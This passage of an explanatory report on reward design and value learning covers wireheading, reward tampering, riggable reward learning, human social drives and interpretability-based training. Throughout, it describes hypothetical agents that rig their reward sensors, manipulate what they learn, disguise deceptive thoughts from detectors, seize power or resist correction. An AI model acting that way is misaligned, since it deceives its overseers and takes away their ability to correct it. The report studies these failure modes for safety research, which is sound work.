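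The formula judges an action by what the agent will believe afterwards. *Value learners and wireheading*, a post about Dewey's proposal, explains that a drone needs this to deliver a sandwich properly. Suppose the drone doesn't know which of two houses placed the order. Its present utility function is split evenly between them, so delivering to either house is worth 0.5, and stopping to read the order seems like a waste of time. But the drone can expect to score 1 by the utility function it will have after reading.

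This resembles the hedonistic agent that swapped its utility function for an easier one. According to the post, a value learner can't wirehead in the usual way, because P(u | h), rather than any physical change to the agent, determines what it learns. That helps only if the designers' formula gives the right weight to histories in which the agent has interfered with the evidence. Armstrong (2015) explains in *Motivated Value Selection* that the danger is greater than in ordinary learning because an agent that is learning values already has some, and they can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns next.

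### Learning from a person who knows

A person's behaviour is one source of evidence about value. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot should learn to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them. For example, if it sees that people want coffee in the morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

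In one example, the human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Since it will learn nothing more, its best choice is the one that would earn the most reward if θ equaled its average estimate.

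Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. A robot that expected this kind of behaviour would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 staples. The human does better by making one of each:

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
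| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 in reward to teach the robot, and this brings in an extra 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). So a robot that assumes people always act as experts will misread people who are trying to teach it.

The team also simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid to show it where the rewards were. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards better on all three measures when the demonstrations were designed to teach than when they came from an expert. An expert would go to the best spot and stay there, but the teacher in the team's example also visited the second-best area. The robot learned most when it assumed that the human was fairly good, but not perfect,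 at choosing actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal solution requires the person and the agent to follow an agreed strategy, and nobody can program a person to do that. They also treat the person's preferences, θ, as fixed, but people's preferences change, and daily conversations with an agent may contribute to that change.

### A written reward as a clue

Designers can also write a reward function and let the agent treat it as evidence about what they value. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests the robot only on maps with dirt and grass, and her reward function doesn't cover lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into any lava it meets.

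Their robot assumes instead that Alice chose a reward that works well where she tested it:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × E[true return in training])

The expectation is taken over the behaviour of a robot that follows the written reward, and β measures how good a designer the robot thinks Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Because the training maps contain no lava, a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. The robot therefore remains uncertain about how bad lava is.

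Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and crossing it would save steps worth 1 point. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The shortcut could leave the robot 9 points worse off than going round, so it goes round.

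In simulated tests, 5% of the squares on the new maps were lava. The cautious robot largely avoided them, while a literal robot often did not. In another version, two sensors had always agreed during training, but on the new maps one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The robot allowed for the possibility that Alice's reward relied on either sensor, and headed for a target that both identified. It also avoided lava when it had only raw measurements of each square and no lava detector. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into one of the three familiar terrain types.

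The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, and its model treats the designer's mistakes as random. If Alice consistently overlooked something in the situations she did test, the robot would treat the resulting errors as evidence of what she wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask designers further questions.

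### Ruling out evidence that is too convenient

These agents learn from people, but an agent can also learn a utility function from an ordinary reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this alone doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the signal. In their model, the true utility of a state produces an inner reward. The agent sees only its sensor's reading of that reward, and it may be able to alter the sensor, much as with the delusion box.

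Suppose a chess agent thinks that its true goal is probably to win but might be to lose:

| Outcome | Utility if the goal is to win (probability 2/3) | Utility if the goal is to lose (probability 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Agent loses | −1 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to always read 1. A reading of 1 after a loss makes sense only if the goal was to lose, so the agent will conclude that it has achieved its goal. It gives this plan a value of 1 and the neutral position a value of 0. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would, so its designers gain nothing by having it learn about utility.

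Their remedy is to compare two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will see a reading r in state s, taking into account anything it has done to the sensor. C(r | s) is the probability of the same reward according to its beliefs about its utility function. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it could lead to and every reading,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent is certain to see a 1 after losing, so B is 1. But it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that a loss is worth 1, so C is 1/3 and the rule forbids the plan. The rule allows losing with an unaltered sensor, but the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

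Under this constraint, the value of an action reduces to

Σ B(s | action) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states and utility functions. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to rig it. It can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge, where the decision to look shouldn't change your mind about whether there is any, but what you see should. Rigging the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

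Designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper with its sensor. In a toy test with ten possible utility functions, a reward maximiser always chose a rigged sensor. Under most settings, the constraint allowed the agent that treated reward as evidence to choose only unrigged sensors.

However, the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. It also assumes that the two predictions match whenever the sensor is honest, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this in a realistic agent. If the predictions differed while the sensor was honest, the rule would forbid harmless actions. The rule can also allow a broken sensor. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, because the agent expects a 0 anyway. The agent has no reason to break its sensor like this, but it might do so by accident.

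### Reward in people and animals

Philosophers and psychologists face a similar problem when they use reinforcement learning to explain natural minds. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) called it the puzzle of reward. Whatever corresponds to reward in people should be simple enough to come from innate signals, because it has to drive learning from birth. But it should also be what people ultimately try to achieve, and that doesn't seem so simple.

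Nativism is the view that reward consists of the signals that food, sex and injury trigger. This explains learning well, but it implies that science and love are merely means to more of these signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. De Font-Reaulx objects that compulsively scrolling through bad news is a little like pressing the button, yet we regard it as a problem and can resist it when we think about it.

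The rival view is that reward comes from achieving goals, including ones we acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing our children flourish. De Font-Reaulx associates it with *Where does value come from?*, where Juechems and Summerfield discuss theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states. The objection is that people presumably learn new goals, and learning requires something to aim at. If only an earlier goal can provide that, we need to explain where that goal came from, and so on.

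According to evidentialism, reward signals are innate and simple, but they are only evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind tries to maximise, which de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. Similarly, we use the pattern of light on the retina to judge how far away an object is, but our judgement is about the object, not the retina. On this view, the mind can discount a manufactured reward, just as we can discount an optical illusion once we know how it works.

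Other evidence can change our values too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before tasting it. On this view, people can revise what they want while their ultimate aim stays the same, which avoids the regress.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size. This quantity need not exist in the outside world. For example, we could explain the behaviour of Kurt, an imaginary man who tries to maximise holiness, even if nothing is holy. This definition may satisfy a psychologist, but it doesn't specify what designers should want an agent to value, because an agent could treat its rewards as evidence of holiness, be perfectly rational and never do what its designers want.

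De Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, includes a chapter on the same idea and takes it further. De Font-Reaulx argues that rational agents don't determine an option's value any more than they determine its weight, and have to estimate both from evidence.

### Ant larvae and explaining away

Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) that reward is evidence about one's own values. They start from the common experience of trying something and finding it disappointing. People who then say they had only thought they wanted it seem to have beliefs about their own values, which they correct when they get new evidence.

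Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. The narrator tries some and enjoys them, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, the narrator realises that any insect would have caused the disgust. It is therefore weak evidence about whether escamoles are bad by the narrator's own values, an inference statisticians call explaining away.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a dish is bad by your own values, and a bad dish disgusts you 90% of the time. If a good dish disgusts you only 10% of the time, feeling disgust raises the probability that the dish is bad to 90%. But if the dish contains insects, and even a good insect dish disgusts you 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. The disgust is equally strong in both cases, but you learn much less from it when you know the insects could have caused it. For the same reason, an agent that recognises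 that a sensor is rigged discounts the sensor's reading.

In the discussion of the essay, a reader objected that people's values change and are not there to discover. If you try escamoles and like them, it is hard to say whether you always liked them. The reader compared this with wine, which changes as it matures rather than becoming what it always was. The objection is weaker when the hidden quantity is somebody else's aim, which exists whether or not the agent has learned it. But it applies again if the designers' own aim is unsettled, because the agent may then help decide the aim it is supposed to discover.

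### What the signal has to get right

De Font-Reaulx also gives a formal model in which a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent doesn't observe this value, but receives a signal o whose probability depends on it. After each step, it updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule and estimates values by averaging over the possibilities for θ. If its model is correct and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its estimates converge on the true values.

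The agent doesn't have to use Bayes' rule. It can use the signal in place of the reward in ordinary temporal-difference learning. In small environments where the agent stores a separate value for each state, this converges on the true values for its policy under the standard conditions for such learning, provided that the signal is unbiased:

E[o | s, a, s′, θ] = u_θ(s, a, s′)

Individual reward signals may be wrong, but they have to be right on average for every kind of step. De Font-Reaulx's example of a biased signal is sweetness when basic value is healthy eating. If an agent learns from sweetness, its values won't converge on a healthy diet, however much it eats.

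More data can make this worse. In the earlier example of an activity with hidden value θ, the true value might be 0 while the readings are 1 too high on average. After 99 readings that average 1, the agent would estimate θ at 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.1. That estimate is nearly ten standard deviations from the truth, and the agent would be unaware of the error.

Designers could let the agent allow for bias. Suppose it thinks the bias, like θ, has mean 0 and variance 1. Even from unlimited readings that average 2, it can then learn only that θ and the bias add up to 2. Its best estimate of θ is 1, and the variance never falls below 1/2. The agent no longer becomes confident in a wrong value of θ, but it needs another source of evidence to find the right one.

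So designers still have to specify how the signal relates to value, in de Font-Reaulx's proposal as in Dewey's. This link may be easier to specify than a complete utility function, since a designer could know that people's ratings are evidence of what they want without being able to define what they want. But an agent can't check the link against value, because it never observes value.

The simple update rule also doesn't protect against wireheading. If an agent using it rigs its sensor to show 100, the agent counts the 100 like any other reward and raises its estimate of rigging's value. Convergence doesn't prevent this, because the rigged signal is biased. To resist wireheading, the agent needs a model of where its signals come from, or a constraint like the one Everitt and Hutter propose.

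Byrnes made a related objection in the discussion of his *Reward Function Design*. A reader, paul dfr, had distinguished a reward that constitutes what the agent is trying to maximise from one that is only evidence of it. Byrnes answered that the reward function is whatever fills the reward slot in the algorithm, and that how the trained agent relates to it is a computer science question whose answer depends on the algorithm. He added that people's feelings about their innate drives don't fit either description well.

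The reader replied that a designer can separate the two roles in code. In ordinary temporal-difference learning, one number plays both roles, but a designer could write an agent that maximises a hidden quantity and treats the reward as a noisy reading of it. The reader was not aware of any well-known algorithm that does exactly this, though cooperative inverse reinforcement learning uses similar ideas. Byrnes's objection is still a useful test, because calling a reward "evidence" changes nothing unless the agent also calculates differently, as Everitt and Hutter's constrained agent does.

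An agent that does calculate differently might be safer in another way. Paul dfr suggests that when such an agent is unsure whether its rewards are accurate, it has a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since later evidence might show that it was wrong about what is valuable. In the opening example, an agent that commits before seeing an honest reading gives up an average of 0.28. But this reason for caution disappears once the agent is certain, and a biased signal can make it certain of something false.

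### When the agent can influence what it learns

In the opening example, rigging changes the reading but not the activity's hidden value. In many practical schemes, however, the right reward is whatever a person says it is, and the agent may be able to affect what the person says. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximise it.

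A learning process assigns a probability to each reward function R after each history h. Armstrong and colleagues call it uninfluenceable if

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where μ is a possible environment and the sum runs over all of them. The environment settles which reward is right, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. A weaker condition is that the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. If so, the process is unriggable, and otherwise it is riggable.

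Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if that is the child's goal, while becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if that is the goal. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

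Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother:

| Child asks | Reward if the goal is banking | Reward if the goal is medicine | Goal the child learns | Reward the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | banking | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | medicine | 1 |

Asking the mother gives the child less reward under either goal it might have, but the child asks her anyway to end up with the easier goal, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice with certainty. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the best policy to sacrifice reward in this way.

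An agent may also choose not to learn. In a small simulated grid, a robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Either parent would have told it to become a doctor, but until it asked, its reward function was an even mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. It therefore went straight for the money without asking. It scored 4.9 under the mixed reward function but −0.1 under the correct one, the doctor's, when it could have scored 0.9.

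Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent flips the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

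An agent told to maximise the reward function its designers will write down in an hour can write one itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose telling it to maximise the function the designers would have written if they had never switched it on. Anything the agent writes is then no evidence of what that function would have been. In the grid, a robot that used what the mother would have said if the robot had followed a fixed default policy went straight to the right object.

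This makes any learning process uninfluenceable in theory, but designers have to define the imaginary situation precisely, and the agent has to work out what people would have done in it. Designers also lose some freedom to change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to correct an agent's values later may have to give it some opportunity to influence those corrections.

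## Could human innate drives serve as a model?

An agent that treats reward as evidence still needs a signal that is right on average, and people may come close to having one. They learn from innate rewards such as food, warmth and relief from pain, yet most come to care about others, even when nobody is watching. Byrnes concludes in *Reward Function Design* that some reward function can apparently produce an agent that isn't ruthless, and that designers should find out how that function works.

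The argument assumes that people care about others for their own sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, Batson (2009) quotes La Rochefoucauld's opinion that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain, and defends the opposite hypothesis, that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Byrnes traces kindness to reward, but this doesn't commit him to La Rochefoucauld's opinion, because the reward that shaped a motive need not be what the motive aims at, as Turner argued about people who eat pizza with friends.

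### Harming aliens that nobody will ever see

Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a deal every day. On the first day, he can press a button that puts a speck of dust in the eye of a very distant alien, and in exchange 100,000 people will never catch HIV. He would press it. By the tenth day, the button destroys a planet of billions of happy aliens, and in exchange his spouse gets a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out and the aliens are too far away for him to see or hear.

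An agent that is penalized only for detected misconduct would have no such reason to refuse. Byrnes thinks he differs from it because, when he thinks about the aliens' suffering, his brain produces a negative reward as real and immediate as the one from a stubbed toe.

He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's actions and the state of the world outside it. Human rewards can also depend on thoughts. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets a reward at that moment, although only their thoughts have changed. Artificial agents seldom have rewards of this kind, though some receive one for curiosity.

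Evolution can build a circuit that reacts to a visible spider by detecting a certain kind of shape and movement, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. Suppose seeing a spider brings a reward of −1, and a hidden spider seems similar enough that its value starts at −0.8. If only the value function generalises in this way, the person receives no penalty while the spider is out of sight. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, the hidden spider's value shrinks to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1, so the person learns to deal with spiders by closing their eyes.

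If the generalisation happens before the brain computes the reward, the thought of the hidden spider brings a real reward of −0.8 every time. Its value therefore stays at −0.8, and the person keeps avoiding it.

### How crude detectors could lead to compassion

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way for the brain to do this with people. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genes specify. The steering part supplies the rewards, but it can't interpret what the learning part has learned. A belief such as "my friend is in pain" is a pattern of activity in cells that had no fixed meaning at birth, so the genes can't refer to it directly.

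His solution has four steps:

1. Innate detectors respond to signs that a person is present, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal in the steering part that roughly means "I am thinking of a person".
2. The same detectors pull attention towards the person. This interrupts any daydream, so that the brain doesn't link the signal to the wrong thoughts.
3. A predictor in the learning part learns which thoughts go with the signal. It learns only while somebody is present.
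4. When nobody is there, the predictor still responds to thoughts about people, and its output can switch the signal on.

The third step keeps the predictor from making the mistake of the person who closes their eyes. If P is the predictor's response to a thought and D is what the detectors report, a simple version of its learning rule is

P ← P + η(D − P)

where η is the learning rate. When you think about an absent friend, the detectors find nobody and D is 0. If η stayed above zero, every such thought would count as a false alarm, and the response would fade. Byrnes suggests that the brain sets η to zero at these times, so the predictor keeps what it learned from people who were there.

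Compassion also requires a way to register how the other person feels. Byrnes's example is Zoe, a tyrannical boss. One predictor learns from what you see and hear that meetings with Zoe are stressful for you. Another has learned only from your own bodily sensations, so it links the feeling of stress to actual stress. When you notice Zoe, your attention briefly shifts away from your own body. Any feeling that your cortex represents at that moment is probably one you associate with her, and the second predictor responds to it as if it were yours. Because the person signal is on, the steering part can treat that response as information about Zoe.

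Two further quantities turn this information into a reward. One is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and the other, physiological arousal, reflects how much seems to be at stake with this person. As a rough formula,

reward = friendship × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

If a friend (+1) seems to be in pain (−0.8) and arousal is 0.5, the reward is −0.4. If an enemy (−1) seems to be in the same pain, the reward is +0.4.

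### Sympathy, approval and pride

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds:

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

The desire for approval needs no extra circuit. The detectors respond strongly to eye contact and to someone calling for your attention, when the other person is nearly always thinking about you. So you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular. Arousal makes some people's approval matter more. Byrnes's nine-year-old son, for example, craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

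Since thoughts can trigger the circuit, imagining a friend's approval gives a faint version of the reward. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such approval thousands of times a day, and that the faint reward is part of what we call pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels slightly proud to wear them, even when alone.

This matters for safety because pride depends on what a person is doing and thinking now. An agent that cares only about a future state will accept any route to it, including deception. Someone who takes pride in honesty feels bad while telling a lie, even if the lie works. Byrnes contrasts the goal that humans will remain in control with the goal that they will end up in control. An agent could satisfy the second by seizing power and handing it back much later, but this would violate the first.

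But the desire for approval can lead to ordinary scheming, as when someone lies so that a friend will be impressed tomorrow. People can also take pride in whatever the people they admire like, whether that is honesty or jeans. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes says he isn't suggesting that approval rewards would definitely solve the problem for AI.

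### Other accounts of human reward

In 2019, Juechems and Summerfield discussed theories that start from an animal's needs rather than its social life. In these theories, the animal has desired internal states and tries to get closer to them, which explains why a glass of water is worth a lot to a thirsty person and little to someone who has just drunk three. A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested that the brain produces reward in this way, and Byrnes agreed that such feedback is part of the system. The theories don't explain how a desired state could come to include another person's welfare, which Byrnes's circuit is supposed to explain.

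Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, picture internal states as a landscape and reward as the slope in the direction of travel. They take the idea from how simple animals find food. The roundworm *C. elegans* senses relative changes in concentration, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 20. As with the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues, an animal that moves in a circle gains no net reward, as long as the landscape stays the same. Although their own model is of a worm, Sennesh and Ramstead argue that an AI has to model how people's feelings arise if it is to share their values.

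Both accounts mostly concern innate needs. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) asks how things that start out neutral become ends in themselves. If a light regularly comes before food, rats will later press a lever that turns on the light. They might do so only because they expect food, so in 2005 John Parkinson and colleagues made the food unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed the lever for the light. Rigoli concludes that they had come to want the light for its own sake.

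In this report's terms, the rats were treating a learned value as a reward, the error that Marklund and colleagues found dangerous. Rigoli thinks this may be a useful shortcut. Nobody can plan a whole life, or even a game of chess, by working through every possibility, and it is much easier to pursue things that usually lead to reward. Animals also have some protection against pursuing such things indefinitely, because a light that keeps appearing without food eventually stops motivating them.

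Rigoli proposes that people also acquire new ends by imitation. In a 1961 experiment by Albert Bandura, children who had watched someone attack a doll later attacked it themselves, although nobody had rewarded the attacker. Rigoli suggests that they inferred what the attacker wanted and adopted it as a goal. The evidence for this is weaker. Studies of "goal contagion", for instance, show at most that seeing someone pursue money activates a goal in people who already value money. If Rigoli is right, an agent that learned like a child could pick up cruelty as easily as kindness, depending on whom it observed.

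Ordinary learning may explain some sympathy too. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to their own rewards. The effect was small but lasted after the rewards stopped. Beren Millidge has argued that empathy arises naturally, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will also respond to other people's situations.

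Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*. He points out that people can feel quite differently about tofu and feta even though the two are alike in some ways. A brain that kept learning would likewise come to distinguish your pain from mine, because only mine hurts me. If Millidge is right, designers may get some empathy without designing for it, but if Byrnes is right, they have to build in something that stops the agent from unlearning it.

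### An agent that keeps its carer's rewards

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a small artificial agent with something of this kind. It moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. It lost 0.045 reward for each step forward, and a carer gave it 0.4 for reaching a green square. Ignoring the slight discount on later rewards, a four-step trip to a green square earned a total of 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 with the carer and −0.18 without.

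When the carer left after 6,000 rounds, an ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square. This was the right response to its new rewards, but it meant the agent had kept nothing of what the carer had tried to teach.

A second agent used the carer's rewards to train a neural network that predicted them. Its total reward at each step was

U = Rₑ + P × Rₛ + (1 − P) × Rᵢ

where Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the carer's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction. P is 1 when the carer is present and 0 otherwise. After the carer left, this agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose carer had stayed.

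The agents could also keep learning without the carer. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with one obstacle, then removed the carer and added four more obstacles. Agents that learned from their own predicted rewards did better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still received the carer's rewards. The researchers had expected the predicted reward to generalise more easily than the policy, because judging a single action is simpler than choosing a sequence of them.

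In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square. The carer rewarded the agent when the other player reached it, so the agent learned to move the boulder. Only the agent with the predictive network kept helping after the carer left.

The quality of the network was crucial. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent's predicted rewards rose after the carer left, but the agent reached the green square less often. In one example it went round in loops because the network gave inconsistent scores. The carer also has to reward the right thing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner warn that if the carer gives praise as soon as the boulder moves, as someone teaching a child to help might, their agent would learn that moving boulders is the goal.

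Like Byrnes's predictor, the network learns only while the carer is present, so the carer's absence can't undo what it has learned. The experiment shows that this simple arrangement can preserve helpful behaviour. It does not test Byrnes's more ambitious idea, because the network scored actions and positions on a grid, and the agent was too simple to deceive anyone or tamper with the network.

### Where human drives go wrong

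Byrnes's account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he says he is less confident in its more specific parts. He is sure about the innate detectors and the predictors but calls the particular circuits speculative. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, he adds that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't identified the cells that would distinguish friends from enemies. Animal experiments don't settle the matter. For instance, rats will free a trapped companion if they are friendly with it, but Byrnes points out that they might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

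Byrnes thinks that sociopaths have very weak sympathy and approval rewards. If so, these rewards do make a difference, but their strength also matters. He writes that without data he wouldn't know where to start in guessing the right settings, and that tests might give the wrong answer because the real world will differ from the test.

One of the two rewards can also be strong while the other is weak. A reader of *Social drives 2* reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others but having a strong need to be liked. Byrnes's circuit allows for this, because someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but hardly at all to a person glimpsed across the street will mostly learn to seek admiration. An agent like that might behave very well in front of its overseers but care very little about anyone else.

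Even at normal strength, sympathy doesn't always make people kind. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and the easiest remedy is often to think about something else. People can also convince themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, an enemy, or not really a person. Byrnes finds this less puzzling than the fact that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that approval is part of the reason, because people like to imagine that others see them as compassionate.

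The circuit leads directly to cruelty because seeing someone as an enemy makes their pain rewarding. Designers could try to leave out the part that causes this reversal, but an agent could still look away from others' pain.

People can also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears, much as Yudkowsky's imagined AI would be satisfied by tiny mannequins. And if sympathy were our only motive, we would be tempted to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually keeps us from doing such things.

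Rewards from people's own bodies are no more reliable. Rigoli counts addictive drugs as innate rewards because they produce euphoria in almost everyone. With repeated use, a person may want a drug more while enjoying it less.

Copying human drives into a machine would add problems that people don't have. Byrnes notes that an AI could feel compassion for other AIs and be indifferent to humans. In his circuit, the detectors determine who counts, and an agent that grows up mainly among other agents might learn to recognise them as its own kind. Even detectors that pick out humans would not be enough. If approval matters in proportion to what seems to be at stake, a very capable agent might care as little about our opinion as Byrnes's son cared about the four-year-old's.

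### Would rewarding thoughts teach an agent to disguise them?

Designers can reward an agent's thoughts only if they can read them, and the agent may learn to evade whatever method they use. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. If so, designers could lose their best way to tell what the agent is planning.

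Byrnes replied in February 2026, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees that doing this to language models in the straightforward way is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he argues that the brain avoids the most obvious form of the problem because it stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In a simplified version, the brain scores a plan by adding up its features:

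score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The features x are what the agent believes about the plan, and the weights w are how much it wants each feature. Prediction errors train the beliefs, and rewards train only the weights.

Suppose a plan scores 3 for profit and 2 for deception, and the weights are 1 and 0. The total is 3, so the agent favors the plan. Penalties for deceptive thoughts then lower the second weight to −2, so the total falls to −1 and the agent drops the plan. The deception score stays at 2, because the agent needs accurate beliefs to predict what will happen. Byrnes says that in this brain-like design "the loop doesn't close", meaning that the penalty doesn't change the deception score. In a language model, the same penalty could change the features themselves, so that the model kept the plan but represented it in a way the detector could no longer read.

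His earlier essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) explains why a brain would need this separation. In its example, Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling noise, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. If the bad experience could change every part of his brain, he might become less keen on camping, which would be useful. But he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or stop recognising spiders.

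A week after the February post, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose an agent already has two deceptive plans, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. Training won't directly create the second plan, but if the agent happens to try it, the lack of a penalty will make the agent more likely to use it again. The agent might also reach the second plan gradually, through plans that set off the detector less and less.

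People seem to do something similar. In the comments, Byrnes gives the example of autistic people who find eye contact overwhelming and unconsciously learn to direct their attention in ways that avoid it. They may still understand that someone is angry, but the knowledge no longer triggers the usual reaction. Looking away from a suffering friend works the same way. The agent's beliefs stay accurate, but it steers its attention so that they don't reach the circuit that computes the reward. Byrnes therefore accepts that the approach may not work at all, and defends it only as worth studying.

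Others object to the research itself, because developers might adopt its methods and thereby break the tools they use to check their models. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replies that leading developers are unlikely to adopt such methods casually, because rebuilding their training systems would be very troublesome.

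A practical obstacle is that today's language models have no separate store of desires for a reward to change. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested gradient routing, which confines each kind of training to chosen parts of a network. Rewards based on a model's thoughts could then change its desires but not its beliefs, though the reader acknowledged that nobody knows whether a network can keep the two separate without becoming less capable.

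## Can a reward be made safe without knowing the right values?

Designers who don't know which values a reward should teach might still choose a form of reward that makes mistakes less harmful. They could make the agent so averse to risk that it prefers a small payment to a gamble on taking over the world, or give it a goal under which it gains nothing by resisting correction. Both ideas came up in the discussion of *Reward Function Design*.

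### Making large gains worth little

Suppose an agent has come to value paperclips, which its designers never wanted. It expects them to correct it or switch it off once they notice, so it has little to lose by trying to take over. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and others propose giving such an agent something to lose. Designers would pay it for cooperating and train it to value resources, such as money and computing time, according to

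u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth, including the present value of payments it expects later, and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. An agent with nothing has a utility of 0, and no fortune is worth more than 1. An even chance of unlimited resources or nothing is therefore worth at most ½. A sure payment x is worth more than that if

1 − e^(−αx) > ½, which means x > ln 2/α

With α = 0.01 and wealth in dollars, any amount above $69.31 is enough, whereas an agent that valued every dollar equally would need more than half the universe.

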